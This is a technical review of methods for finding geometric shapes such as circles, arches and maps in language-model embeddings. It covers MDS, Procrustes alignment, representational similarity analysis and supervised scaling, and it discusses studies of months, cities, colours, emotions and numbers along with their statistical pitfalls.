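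Engels and colleagues found their weekday and month circles without starting from the calendar. They grouped a sparse autoencoder's directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt GPT-2's activations from one group at a time, and scored 1,000 groups on two properties. A group scores high if its pattern in a plane doesn't split into two independent quantities and few of its points lie close to any single line. The weekdays ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. The researchers had already picked out these three by eye, so the ranking tests the score as much as the circles. The score doesn't test whether a curve closes, so a horseshoe could score as high as a ring.

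A closed loop has its items in the correct order, with the first and last also close together. December's vector is about as near to January's as to November's, and Sunday's is near Monday's. Word statistics from Wikipedia are enough to produce this, because winter words appear around both December and January. A language model trained on similar text could learn the loop from these statistics without needing to count through the months or days in a cycle.

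Word embeddings are the clearest example, because they have the ring of months but are a fixed list of vectors and perform no calendar arithmetic. Llama 3.1 8B does perform it. For a question such as "what month is six months after August?", it combines its inputs at the last token in layer 18, and Feucht and colleagues looked for the circle there. They found a circle at the month's own token throughout the model, but at the last token they could not find one reliably until layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum. Llama's errors fit this account too. It answered 82% of month questions correctly for intervals of up to a year, and most of its mistakes came when the answer lay past December. If the model simply rotated a circle, going from December to February would be no harder than going from March to May.

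We should expect smooth, slow waves by default. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of networks trained on arithmetic and nuclear physics, discusses "phantom oscillations", waves that PCA produces when the data contain no oscillation. Noise, smooth change over time or space, and small shifts between observations can all cause them. Characteristically, each component has its own frequency, and the lowest frequencies explain the most variance. The formula for years has the same pattern. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, similarly warn neuroscientists that PCA optimises particular statistical features, which may not match the most intuitive explanation.

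A departure from that signature is more informative about what a network has learned than an arch is. In the physics network, the first two components of the embeddings for proton numbers separated even numbers from odd ones. An even–odd split is the fastest alternation possible along a list, so smoothness alone would place it last among the components. The split also has a physical basis, since protons pair up in the nucleus.

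### Telling a horseshoe from a circle

With a short-range similarity, the tips of a horseshoe curl so far inwards that it can pass for a ring with one wide gap. The formulas for months and years, both with a width of 1, suggest what to compare:

| | Closed loop | Straight order |
|---|---|---|
| Squared amplitudes, largest first | 0.184, 0.184, 0.049, 0.049 | 0.391, 0.170, 0.080, 0.048 |
| Sign changes along the order, by component | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
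| Chord distance between neighbours, for twelve items | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Chord distance between first and last | 0.48 | 1.32 |

The easiest way to tell a loop from a straight order is to measure the distance between the first and last items in the full embeddings, not on the map. This distance is similar to that between any two neighbours if the items form a loop, but it is the largest in the table, or nearly tied for the largest, if they form a straight order. The map can make the ends of a straight order look much closer than they are. When similarity falls by a factor of e over a tenth of the line, the ends are 1.41 apart in the full space but only 0.49 apart in two dimensions.

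Telling a loop from a line by its eigenvalues takes more care. On an even loop the eigenvalues come in equal pairs, but real data will split the pairs somewhat. The legislators' second and third eigenvalues, for example, differ by 17% although the model makes them equal. The first two eigenvalues of the short-range line differ by only about 20%, so they could be mistaken for a pair. The third eigenvalue is a better guide, because it is 73% of the second on that line but only 54% on a loop with the same width.

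Plotting higher components can also create loops. If the items have a straight order, plotting the second component against the third gives a curve that crosses itself, with about two-thirds of the items on a closed loop and a tail at each end. Engels and colleagues usually plotted these two components because they showed the circles best, so the check on the first and last items matters even more for their plots.

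Their circle of years shows why. 1999 doesn't lead back to 1900, so a closed ring would be surprising, and Karkada and colleagues' formula predicts an open curve. Modell and colleagues got a near-perfect order from route lengths through the same GPT-2 features, which shows that the curve is open. On a closed ring, there would have been a short route from 1900 to the late 1990s in the other direction, and the correlation with the true order would have been close to zero.

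Route lengths are a less reliable measure of spacing when similarity decays exponentially, a case that Modell and colleagues' cosine hypothesis rules out. The chord distance across a small gap d is then about √(2d), so doubling the gap lengthens the step by only 41%. Evenly spaced items, such as consecutive years, still give equal steps. For unevenly spaced items, such as the dates of battles or the ages of famous people, the route would recover the order but make long gaps look too short.

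## Checking recovered maps against cities, colours and emotions

Stress and eigenvalues measure only how well a map fits the distances that produced it. For cities, colours and emotions, researchers can also compare the map with data from outside the model. For example, they can compare a map of cities with latitude and longitude, a map of colours with a colour space based on human perception, and a map of emotions with people's ratings of how pleasant and how intense each emotion is. This comparison needs care because flexible methods find a partial match between almost any two small maps.

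### Fitting one map to another

The first step is to line the map up with the reference by Procrustes alignment. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, look for the rotation or reflection Q and the scale a that minimise

‖aXQ − Y‖²

Each row of X holds an item's coordinates on the MDS map, the same row of Y holds its coordinates on the reference map, and both maps have a mean of zero. The solution comes from the small table XᵀY. A singular value decomposition writes this table as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and Σ has two non-negative numbers, σ₁ and σ₂, on its diagonal. The best Q is UVᵀ, and the best a is (σ₁ + σ₂)/‖X‖². The aligned map then reproduces this share of the reference map's variation:

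R² = 1 − ‖aXQ − Y‖² / ‖Y‖² = (σ₁ + σ₂)² / (‖X‖² ‖Y‖²)

A perfect match gives an R² of 1, but a poor match can also give a high R². Suppose four towns lie at the corners of a square, (±1, ±1), and the model's map squashes the square to half its height. The singular values are 4 and 2, ‖X‖² is 5 and ‖Y‖² is 8, so R² is 36/40, or 0.9. If the map flattens the square to a line, so that the towns coincide in pairs, R² is still 0.5.

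Unrelated maps also get an R² above zero, because the alignment uses whichever rotation, reflection and scale fit best. For two unrelated flat maps of n items, each spread equally in both directions, the average R² is roughly 1.5/(n − 1). That is about 0.03 for 50 cities, 0.09 for 17 emotions and 0.25 for seven weekdays.

A permutation test takes this into account. The researcher shuffles the labels on one map, repeats the alignment and records the new R². After T shuffles, the p-value is

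p = (1 + number of shuffles with R² at least as high as the real one) / (T + 1)

Choi and Weber use 2,000 shuffles, so their smallest possible p-value is about 0.0005. A small p-value means the map places the items better than random labels would, but the map may still be inaccurate. It could recover one axis of the reference and miss the other completely. Researchers who test every layer and report the best one also need a stricter test, in which they record the best score across all layers for each shuffle.

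### Comparing whole tables of distances

A two-dimensional map may lose most of the variation, so many studies skip it and correlate the model's distance table directly with a human one. This method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), comes from neuroscience and usually computes a rank correlation between the entries above the diagonals of the two tables.

Pairs of items are not independent data. Fifty cities form 1,225 pairs, but each city belongs to 49 of them, so a single misplaced city changes 49 distances. For two unrelated sets of 50 normally distributed positions on a line, the correlation between their tables of squared distances varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.07, whereas the formula for 1,225 independent pairs gives 0.03. A researcher who used that formula would often mistake a chance correlation for a real relationship.

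The Mantel test avoids this by shuffling items instead of pairs. It reorders the rows and columns of one table in the same way, so all 49 of a city's distances stay together, and then recomputes the correlation. As with Procrustes alignment, the p-value comes from how often a shuffled table gives at least as high a correlation as the original.

Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, compare four language models with human data on colour, pitch, taste and emotion. They get confidence intervals by resampling the items, which is less safe than shuffling them because resampling can draw the same item more than once. The copies are at distance zero from each other in both the model and human distance tables, and these matching zeros raise the correlation.

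Human judgements are noisy, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1 with them. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the upper limit by randomly splitting the human raters into two groups and comparing their judgements. A correlation of 0.3 is close to this limit if the two groups correlate at 0.35, but far below it if they correlate at 0.9.

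Kernel alignment is another way to compare tables. It turns each distance into a similarity, double-centres both tables and computes the cosine between them, treating each table as one long vector:

KA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ K²ᵢⱼ × Σ L²ᵢⱼ)

If the similarities are dot products, K is the table B from classical MDS. Kernel alignment depends on every dimension of the model's space, so it can be low even when a map looks perfect. Suppose the reference varies equally along three dimensions, and the model reproduces them exactly but also varies by the same amount along 72 others. The alignment is 3/√(75 × 3), or 0.2. If the model varied slightly more along those three dimensions than along the others, a three-dimensional MDS map of its embeddings would match the reference exactly.

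### Fifty cities in three newspapers

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, asked whether newspaper text contains enough information to draw a map of the United States. They chose 50 of the largest cities and sampled three to five million words from each of three newspapers. They applied latent semantic analysis, an early embedding method that counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses the counts to 300 numbers per word. They then tabulated the cosines between the cities' vectors.

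The program used the straight-line distance between rows of the cosine table instead of one minus the cosine, so two cities were close if they had similar cosines with all 50 cities. This roughly squares the eigenvalues, which gives the largest ones a greater share of the total. For the noisy clock face, it would raise the first two axes' share of the variation from 61% to 92%.

They then compared the two-dimensional map with the real one using bidimensional regression, which fits one map to another much as Procrustes alignment does. It gives a correlation whose square corresponds to R².

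| Source of the map | Stress | Correlation with longitude | Correlation with latitude | Correlation of whole maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 0.321 | 0.607 | 0.322 | 0.529 |
| *New York Times* | 0.353 | 0.286 | 0.403 | 0.277 |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 0.344 | 0.324 | 0.437 | 0.427 |
| Word pairs on the web | 0.402 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Students' drawings | – | 0.806 | 0.829 | 0.562 |

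All the correlations are statistically significant, but the maps are rough. The squared whole-map correlations show that the newspapers account for only 8% to 28% of the variation in the cities' positions. The stress is also high. Kruskal called a stress of 0.2 poor, though Louwerse and Zwaan call the newspaper maps acceptable. For comparison, 50 cities whose input distances were all equal would have a stress of 0.42 if mapped evenly around a ring.

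News stories often begin with a city and its state, which could make cities in the same state look alike. To check for this, Louwerse and Zwaan counted how often two city names occurred within four or five words of each other in a trillion words of web text. The correlations, shown in the fourth row, were similar, but the stress was close to the value for equidistant cities.

For the last row, 28 students from Memphis marked the cities on a blank sheet. They were barely better than the *Wall Street Journal* on the whole map but far better on each axis separately, possibly because a square on the sheet stood for the whole country. This stretches the map from north to south, and the usual form of bidimensional regression can't correct the stretch because it scales both axes equally. The whole-map correlation also depends mostly on longitude, because the cities span 87 degrees from east to west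 and only 26 from north to south.

Louwerse and Zwaan also report that the newspaper-based maps placed frequently mentioned cities more accurately, but the evidence is thin. The most frequent groups contained only five to seven cities, with whole-map correlations of 0.41 to 0.66, and five randomly placed cities would typically reach about 0.5.

Later studies of language models have mostly looked for locations with linear probes instead of scaling.

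### Where the geography comes from

Newspapers might reveal a city's location in two ways. They might mention nearby cities together more often, or they might describe where cities are. Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020), in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, separated the two with artificial texts. They placed 20 cities on a map and wrote a statement for every ordered pair, such as "A is north of B" or "A is far from B". From these they made texts of 10,000 statements each. In some texts every statement appeared equally often, and in others statements about nearby cities appeared more often. (Their printed formula would favour distant cities, but the text describes the opposite.)

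They trained four standard methods on these texts, including latent semantic analysis and a version of word2vec, and applied non-metric MDS to the results. Three maps and two kinds of statement gave 24 tests for each way of sampling. When nearby cities appeared together more often, 23 of the 24 recovered maps matched the original significantly, with correlations from 0.67 to 1.00. When all pairs were equally frequent, only two did. The other 22 correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.47, about what random placement would give.

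The standard methods therefore captured only how often two cities appeared together, not the content of the statements. A fifth method recovered the maps from the evenly sampled texts, so those texts did contain the necessary information. This method stores every statement separately and compares two cities by how the statements relate each of them to the same third city.

Avery and colleagues conclude that standard methods need direct co-occurrence to reproduce a map, which is true of their artificial texts but probably not of ordinary language. In Karkada and colleagues' test, seasonal words were enough to keep the months in a ring without direct co-occurrence. The artificial texts contain no words that could link cities in this way. Real newspapers mention rivers, states, sports teams and weather, which could place two cities near each other even if no article named both.

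### Colours: early evidence for a match

Colour is a harder test than geography because text describes colours without showing them. The usual reference is CIELAB, whose three dimensions are lightness, red to green, and blue to yellow.

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the distances between 18 English colour words in three early language models with the distances between the colours in CIELAB space. Each word's CIELAB position was the average of the colours people gave that name. The highest Kendall's rank correlation was 0.33, which means that about two thirds of the comparisons between distances had the same order in the model as in CIELAB. Shuffling the colours removed the correlation.

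That highest value comes from the best layer of RoBERTa when the input was a single colour word. The average over layers in that condition was close to zero, so the maximum partly reflects the choice of layer. When the colour words were in sentences, the averages were steadier, at about 0.14 to 0.20. FastText, which gives each word a fixed vector, reached 0.23, so much of the match can be achieved without a large model.

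Abdou and colleagues also fitted a linear map from embeddings to CIELAB, which scored about 0.75 after they subtracted the score for shuffled colours. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because random word vectors could also score well. They represented each colour sample by an average of the 18 word embeddings, weighted by how many people used each word for it, and in a space of about 1,000 dimensions a linear map can send 18 independent vectors to any 18 colours.

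In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that models trained on different kinds of data are converging on the same representation of reality. As a case study, they put 20 colour words into three sentences each, such as "This color is red", and averaged each word's embeddings. They avoided the linear map because it distorts distances and overfits so few words. Instead, they applied three-dimensional MDS to the straight-line distances between the averaged embeddings and kept the best of 1,000 fits. They did this for RoBERTa and for SimCSE, a sentence-embedding model built on it.

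They also made a colour map from photographs, without text. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels at most four pixels apart and treated two colours as similar if they occurred together more often than expected by chance. All three maps looked roughly like CIELAB after rotation, reflection and resizing.

The case study reports no score for this match and no comparison with shuffled labels. Alignment makes any map look more like its target, so even 20 random points in three dimensions would have an average R² of about 0.1. The pictures suggest similar colours lie near each other, but they can't show how accurate the distances are.

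### Colours: a weak match over the whole space

Loyola and colleagues reported less favourable results in October 2026. For thousands of colour descriptions, kernel alignment with CIELAB ranged from about 0.0 to 0.2. Alignment peaked between layers 0 and 6, then fell by about 80% by the last layer. Alignment was higher for a set of 122 standard colour samples, so the researchers reduced the English descriptions to 122 as well. The peaks then rose to between 0.20 and 0.26, but alignment still fell towards the output.

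In three of the five models in this control, the peak was at layer 0, the input embeddings, before the model had processed the words in context. Loyola and colleagues averaged over the tokens of each description, so "dark green" and "light green" start out similar because they share a word. Their comparison of descriptions with and without a basic colour word supports this explanation. Those with one peaked at 0.31 to 0.41, and those without one, such as "dull teal", peaked at 0.07 to 0.10.

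The studies differ in almost every choice:

| Study | Items | Distance | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdou and colleagues | 18 colour words | One minus correlation | Rank correlation of tables | Up to 0.33 |
| Huh and colleagues | 20 colour words | Straight line | Aligned maps, judged by eye | Rough match |
| Loyola and colleagues | 122 to 10,000 descriptions | Cosine | Kernel alignment | 0.0 to 0.2 |
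| Singh and Chopra | Numerical colour codes | Cosine | Rank correlation and aligned maps | Ring in early to middle layers |

The results are compatible because a language model can place common colour words in roughly the right order while most of the variation between its vectors has nothing to do with perceived colour. A map of the three largest dimensions may then look good even when kernel alignment over the whole space is low. Loyola and colleagues also caution that the absolute size of their scores depends on the width of the function that turns distances into similarities, so the change across layers is more informative than the value 0.2. Huh and colleagues' main measure, the overlap between nearest neighbours in vision and language models, is also hard to interpret in absolute terms. It reached only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether that is strong or weak alignment.

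Singh and Chopra come closest to the procedure described here, since they apply metric MDS to one minus the cosine. They gave each model a colour as a hexadecimal code, such as #9B081A, and used the activation at the last token. In Llama 3 8B, the colours formed a wheel in the early to middle layers but not in later ones. Loyola and colleagues also found a decline in later layers. However, a hexadecimal code specifies the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, so the wheel may partly reflect the model's ability to decode it.

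Their score for aligned maps is one minus half the squared error left after alignment. If both maps have total size one, this score equals the square root of R², and ten randomly placed items would score about 0.4. This high baseline may be one reason their taste maps aligned well with human maps even though the distance tables agreed poorly.

### Models that see the colours

A model's answers can match human colour judgements better than its embeddings do. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) shows an MDS map of GPT-4's similarity ratings for pairs of colours, and the map reproduces patterns from human data. Such a map shows what the model can report about colours, but the model could work out each rating from facts about the two colours without its embeddings placing them at the corresponding distance.

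In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) asked vision-language models to rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs on a scale from 1 to 9. They used non-metric MDS to turn the ratings into eight-dimensional maps, then aligned the maps with dimensions from human judgements. Their version of Procrustes alignment was more flexible than Choi and Weber's because it could also stretch each dimension separately.

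| Correlation with the human dimension | Lightness | Grain size | Red–green hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, from ratings | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Llama 4 Scout, from ratings | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o, from ratings | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.32 |

Hue was the hardest dimension to recover, even though these models were given images of the rocks. The correlations for hue were even lower for a CLIP model (0.09) and an image classifier (0.01), for which the researchers scaled distances between embeddings. Increasing GPT-4o's map from eight dimensions to ten raised its correlation for hue from 0.32 to 0.80. Some of the rise may have occurred because extra dimensions make a close fit easier, but the eight-dimensional map had probably lost information about hue that the ratings contained.

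### Emotions in nearly equidistant space

Psychologists often describe an emotion by its valence (how pleasant it is) and its arousal (how activated the person feels). In 1980, James Russell arranged emotions in a circle on these two axes. More recent work often finds a V shape, because very pleasant and very unpleasant emotions tend to be higher in arousal than neutral ones.

Choi and Weber gave language models online comments that people had labelled with one of 27 emotions or as neutral, and asked the models to name the emotion. They kept the comments that a model classified correctly and averaged its activations over each comment's tokens. For each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell the activations apart and used its accuracy as the distance. They compared the two-dimensional classical MDS map at each layer with ANEW, a collection of human ratings that covers 17 of the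 28 labels.

The match was significant in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, 17 of 32 layers of Mistral 7B and 34 of 80 layers of Llama 3 70B. With a threshold of 0.05, chance would produce about two to four such layers per model. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the significant layers are not independent confirmations, but the result is clearly better than chance. In Mistral, all of the last 14 layers were significant. Singh and Chopra also found that the arrangement of emotions persisted into later layers better than that of colours.

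Choi and Weber also found significant alignment without classifiers, by averaging the activations for each emotion and using one minus the cosine as the distance. This time the alignment held broadly across all layers.

However, Gemma's emotions were nearly equidistant. The participation ratio was about 17 for 20 emotions, and the maximum, for 20 equidistant items, is 19. With a ratio of 17, a flat map's two axes can hold at most 21% of the variation, compared with 10.5% for equidistant items. This is partly because of the distance measure. Average accuracy in Gemma was above 0.9 in every layer and accuracy cannot exceed 1, so most distances could differ only slightly.

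The flat map therefore shows a small tendency, which readers can recognise from the labels. Joy is slightly closer to gratitude than to anger, but almost every emotion is far from every other. Choi and Weber interpret the map similarly and don't claim that the emotions lie on a two-dimensional surface. A reader who saw only the map's tidy groups of positive and negative emotions would get a very different impression.

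### Is the second axis arousal?

A significant match with valence and arousal could come from valence alone. If the human ratings have twice the standard deviation in valence as in arousal and the two are uncorrelated, a map that contains only valence has an R² of 0.8.

The V shape could also arise because scaling bends a single ordering, here from unpleasant to pleasant, into an arch, with a second axis that separates both ends from the middle. Human arousal ratings also separate the ends from the middle when extreme emotions are more intense than neutral ones, so this axis could correlate with arousal even if the model did not represent arousal. A better test is to compare emotions that are equally unpleasant but differ in arousal, such as anger and sadness.

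Two related studies suggest that arousal is a real dimension of these representations. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) examined emotion vectors in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first principal component explained 26% of the variance and correlated at 0.81 with human valence ratings. The second explained 15% and correlated at 0.66 with arousal. These two axes explain much more of the variance than the two in Gemma.

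*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) repeated the analysis on a Gemma model without chat training, using the same 171 emotion words. On the unpleasant side of the map, "outraged" and "nervous" were at the top and "depressed" and "sullen" at the bottom. On the pleasant side, "excited" was at the top and "loving" at the bottom. A simple arch would not separate emotions vertically at both ends.

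The replication also shows how the choice of words affects a map. Of the 171 words, 93 fell on the negative side. Human ratings, available for 161 of the words, predicted that 101 of those would be negative, but only 88 were. The negative tilt therefore came from the word list and not from the model.

### Whether the emotions form a circle

In January 2026, *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?* reported no known case of a circle of emotions in a standard language model, and described a model trained to produce one. A few months later, *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reported such a circle in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models.

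Sun and colleagues averaged the activations for texts expressing each of 27 emotions and subtracted the average for neutral texts. They also asked the model to rate each emotion's valence and arousal. They used several principal components to fit one direction to each set of ratings, and plotted the emotions in the resulting plane. The fitted positions correlated at 0.96 to 0.97 with the valence ratings and 0.79 to 0.87 with the arousal ratings. If the ratings form a circle, a plane fitted this closely to them will tend to show one too. The method makes a circle much more likely than unsupervised scaling does, although Sun and colleagues point out that it does not strictly guarantee one.

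The emotions also form only a loose circle. Dividing their average distance from the centre by the standard deviation of those distances gives 4.08, 3.13 and 2.76 for the three models. This ratio would be infinite for a perfect ring and 2.83 for points spread evenly over a filled disc, so the third model's emotions are no more ring-like than a disc.

Sun and colleagues also tested the two directions on 44,728 English words with human ratings, almost none of which they had used in the fit. At the best layers, the correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. They attribute the difference to context, since it is harder to tell from a single word how activated a person is than whether the feeling is pleasant.

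## Testing rival shapes and whether the model uses them

Sun and colleagues fitted directions to known emotion labels. Researchers can make this kind of test fairer by naming several rival shapes, fitting each one to the same activations and comparing how well they predict new data. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a method in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*.

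### From a formula to a projection

In supervised scaling, every prompt has a label y, such as a date's position in the year, from 0 for 1 January to 1 for 31 December. A hypothesis about the shape is a formula for the ideal distance d between two labels. With δ = |yᵢ − yⱼ|, the formulas for a line and a circle are

line: d = δ

circle: d = 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ))

The circle formula gives the chord distance between two points on a circle of radius one. New Year's Day and New Year's Eve are as far apart as possible on the line, but they are at the same point on the circle. Tiblias and colleagues also wrote formulas for a semicircle, logarithmic versions of the line and semicircle, a circle measured by arc length, and clusters that are all equally far apart.

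The next step is to find a linear projection W that turns each activation x, with its thousands of coordinates, into a point with three. The distances between the projected points should match the ideal ones, so the loss to minimise is

L = Σ (|W(xᵢ − xⱼ)|² − d²ᵢⱼ)²

Minimising L directly is expensive, so Tiblias and colleagues take a shortcut. They apply classical MDS to the ideal distances, which draws a perfect circle or line without using any activations. They then fit W by regression, so that each activation lands as close as possible to its place on the drawing. To score the fit, they project activations that they had left out and compute

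S = Σ (|W(xᵢ − xⱼ)| − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ d²ᵢⱼ

S is Kruskal's stress without the square root. The reported score is −log S, so higher scores are better. A score of 2.3 means that S is 0.1, which corresponds to a Kruskal stress of roughly 0.32.

### Why the score needs new data

A linear projection can fit almost any target when there are fewer items than coordinates, as with the 18 colour words. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) fitted a linear regression to the activations for 26 numbers, each with 4,096 coordinates. The regression predicted the numbers' logarithms perfectly at every layer, so the fit could not show which layers represented them best. Tiblias and colleagues used about 500 activations per task, with 3,072 coordinates in one of their models, so without held-out data a circle, a line and almost any other shape would have fitted.

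Testing on held-out prompts is not enough to show that a model arranges values in a circle. Suppose a model represents the seven weekdays as seven tight clusters at equal distances from one another. A linear projection can place these clusters around a ring in calendar order, or in any other order, and new prompts will land in the right places because every weekday was in the data used to fit the projection. A stricter test would leave out whole values. For example, a researcher could fit the circle without any dates in March and check whether the March dates land between February and April.

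Tiblias and colleagues also repeated the fits with shuffled labels. For dates, the scores of the three main models fell from 1.9–2.9 to 0.8–1.0, about the score of points scattered at random in a plane. The method therefore doesn't find circles in pure noise. But shuffling also breaks up the clusters, so this control can't show whether the projection imposed a shape on them.

### Which shapes won

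The prompts described three people, each with a date, duration or other expression of time, and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "The first person that took a bus was". The main models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B. At the last token of the prompt, these shapes scored best:

| Information about each person | Question | Best shape |
|---|---|---|
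| Date | Who was first? | Circle |
| Date | Who did it in a given season? | Clusters |
| Date | Who did it in a warm or cold month? | Undecided |
| Duration | Whose activity ends first? | Logarithmic line |
| Frequency | Who does it more often? | Logarithmic line |
| Birth on the day of a historical event | Who is oldest? | Semicircle |
| Time of day | Who was last? | Circle, in most models |
| Time of day | Who did it in the morning, evening and so on? | Clusters |

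Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters had the same best-fitting shapes wherever the three main models agreed. The semicircle for twentieth-century events also fits the open curve that Karkada and colleagues predicted for years. The logarithmic results are less certain because the durations and frequencies in the prompts were spaced roughly logarithmically, as Tiblias and colleagues point out.

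The same dates can form different shapes depending on the question. In Llama 3.2 3B, the dates formed a circle at their own token. At the end of the prompt, they still formed a circle if the question was who came first, but formed clusters if it was about seasons.

A shape can also score higher than its rivals without fitting well. For times of day, the circle scored highest, but its scores of 1.1 to 1.5 were not far above the 1.0 from shuffled labels.

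### Why the scores are so close

Llama 3.2 3B's average scores over 500 resamplings of the prompts show how little separates some rivals:

| Shape | Dates | Historical events | Frequencies | Seasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, chord distances | 2.27 | 1.71 | 1.78 | 6.52 |
| Circle, arc lengths | 2.21 | 1.78 | 1.32 | 2.92 |
| Semicircle | 2.15 | 1.99 | 1.83 | 6.55 |
| Line | 1.85 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 6.31 |
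| Logarithmic line | 1.23 | 1.74 | 3.57 | 6.23 |
| Clusters | 0.46 | 0.58 | 1.12 | 6.85 |

A linear projection can flatten a bend, which helps the straighter shapes. If a model's activations formed a perfect semicircle, projecting them onto its diameter would place the items almost evenly along a line. A straight line would then score at least 4.2, far better than any shape scored for real dates. Fitting straight activations to a curved shape is harder, because a linear projection can't bend a straight line.

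Almost every shape fits when there are few categories. Two groups, such as warm and cold months, can lie on either a line or a semicircle. In Llama 3.1 8B, six of the seven shapes had the same score, 5.703. The exception was the chord circle, whose formula puts the labels 0 and 1 at the same point.

Some shapes also have a maximum score that doesn't depend on the model. By arc length, neighbouring seasons are 1 apart and opposite seasons 2 apart, and no four points in Euclidean space have those distances. Classical MDS approximates them with a square, which would score about 2.9 even if the activations matched it exactly. All seven models that Tiblias and colleagues resampled scored between 2.8 and 3.1. Clusters are similarly limited for dates, because at most four points can be equidistant in three dimensions. The clusters' poor score of 0.46 therefore doesn't rule out that the model keeps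 its dates in separate clusters.

Tiblias and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, repeated five times, to choose the best of seven shapes. In each repetition, they divided the prompts into ten parts and scored each part using a fit to the other nine. The Friedman test ranks the shapes within each of the 50 runs and checks whether their average ranks differ more than expected by chance. The Nemenyi test then gives how far apart two average ranks must be for the difference to be significant. For most tasks, the winner was not significantly better than the shapes in second to fourth place.

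They then resampled the prompts 500 times, and every winner except the one for warm and cold months became significant. This is limited evidence, because the gap that the Nemenyi test requires shrinks from 1.27 ranks for 50 runs to 0.40 for 500, even though the extra runs add no new prompts. The circle for dates also won in five instruction-tuned models from three families, which is better evidence.

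### Scaling, probes and supervised scaling

Supervised scaling is a linear probe that predicts a position on a shape produced by MDS, rather than a label such as a city's latitude.

| Method | What the researcher supplies | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| MDS | Distances between embeddings | The largest differences between the items form this shape |
| Linear probe | A label for every item | A weighted sum of the coordinates recovers the label |
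| Supervised scaling | Labels and a formula for distances | Some projection of the activations resembles this shape |

Unsupervised scaling can find a shape nobody expected, but it may miss one that accounts for little of the variation. A probe or a supervised projection can find a weak pattern among thousands of coordinates, so its success doesn't show that the pattern is prominent. Supervised scaling also tests only the shapes the researcher lists, so if the true shape isn't among them, a wrong one will still come out as the best fit.

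In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed that probes can read locations from language models' activations. Tiblias and colleagues note that Gurnee and Tegmark considered only a flat map, and they compared four shapes in three models using prompts about where people live. The sphere scored highest in all three models. In Llama 3.2 3B, it scored 2.29, compared with 2.12 for great-circle distances, 2.07 for a cylinder and 1.93 for a flat map.

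The sphere's lead over the flat map is informative, because a flat map separates places on either side of the 180th meridian. Classical MDS of great-circle distances produces nearly the same sphere, only larger, and it scores lower because straight-line distances cannot match arc lengths, so the sphere's lead over great-circle distances is not informative.

### Numbers: a line, a logarithm or a jump at ten

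Researchers have disagreed about whether language models space numbers evenly or logarithmically. Cacioli tested both ideas on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five sentences such as "The number 20 is a quantity". After averaging each number's activations over the sentences, he fitted three formulas to the 325 cosine distances between numbers m and n:

linear: d = a + b|m − n|

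logarithmic: d = a + b|log m − log n|

power law: d = a + b|m^β − n^β|

In the Llama layers where the pattern was strongest, the logarithmic formula explained 83–88% of the variance in the distances and the linear formula 14–32%. The best-fitting exponent β was about 0.01, which makes the power law almost identical to the logarithm. The logarithmic formula fit better than the linear one in all 16 upper layers of both models, for numbers, durations and lengths, and with both cosine and Euclidean distances.

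Much of the earlier evidence for even spacing came from linear probes. Cacioli argues that these results are compatible with logarithmic spacing, because a linear probe can recover the number from a smooth logarithmic curve. Karkada and colleagues' probes similarly recovered years from a curve.

Adding a jump between one-digit and two-digit numbers improves the fit further. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) compares the logarithmic distance with a version that adds 1 for every pair on opposite sides of a boundary. For the numbers 4 to 20, with a boundary at 10, the added 1 is larger than the logarithmic distance between any two numbers on the same side, so the formula places every pair that crosses the boundary farther apart than every pair that doesn't.

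In all six models, the version with the jump matched the cosine distances better at every layer in the main analysis. The average rank correlation rose by 0.02 to 0.09. For numbers from 70 to 130, with a boundary at 100, it rose by 0.16 to 0.48 in the five instruction-tuned models. A false boundary at 150 raised the correlation by less than 0.1.

Cacioli attributes the jump to how numbers are written, because temperatures showed no similar jump between cold and hot. In most of the models, 10 takes one more token than 9. Llama 3 uses a single token for each and still shows a jump, although its jump is the smallest of the six.

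For numbers between 70 and 130, the logarithm alone reached a rank correlation of only 0.14 to 0.44 at its best layer in the five instruction-tuned models, compared with 0.60 to 0.92 for numbers between 4 and 20. The logarithm seems to describe the broad spacing from 1 to 1,000 much better than the spacing between neighbouring numbers.

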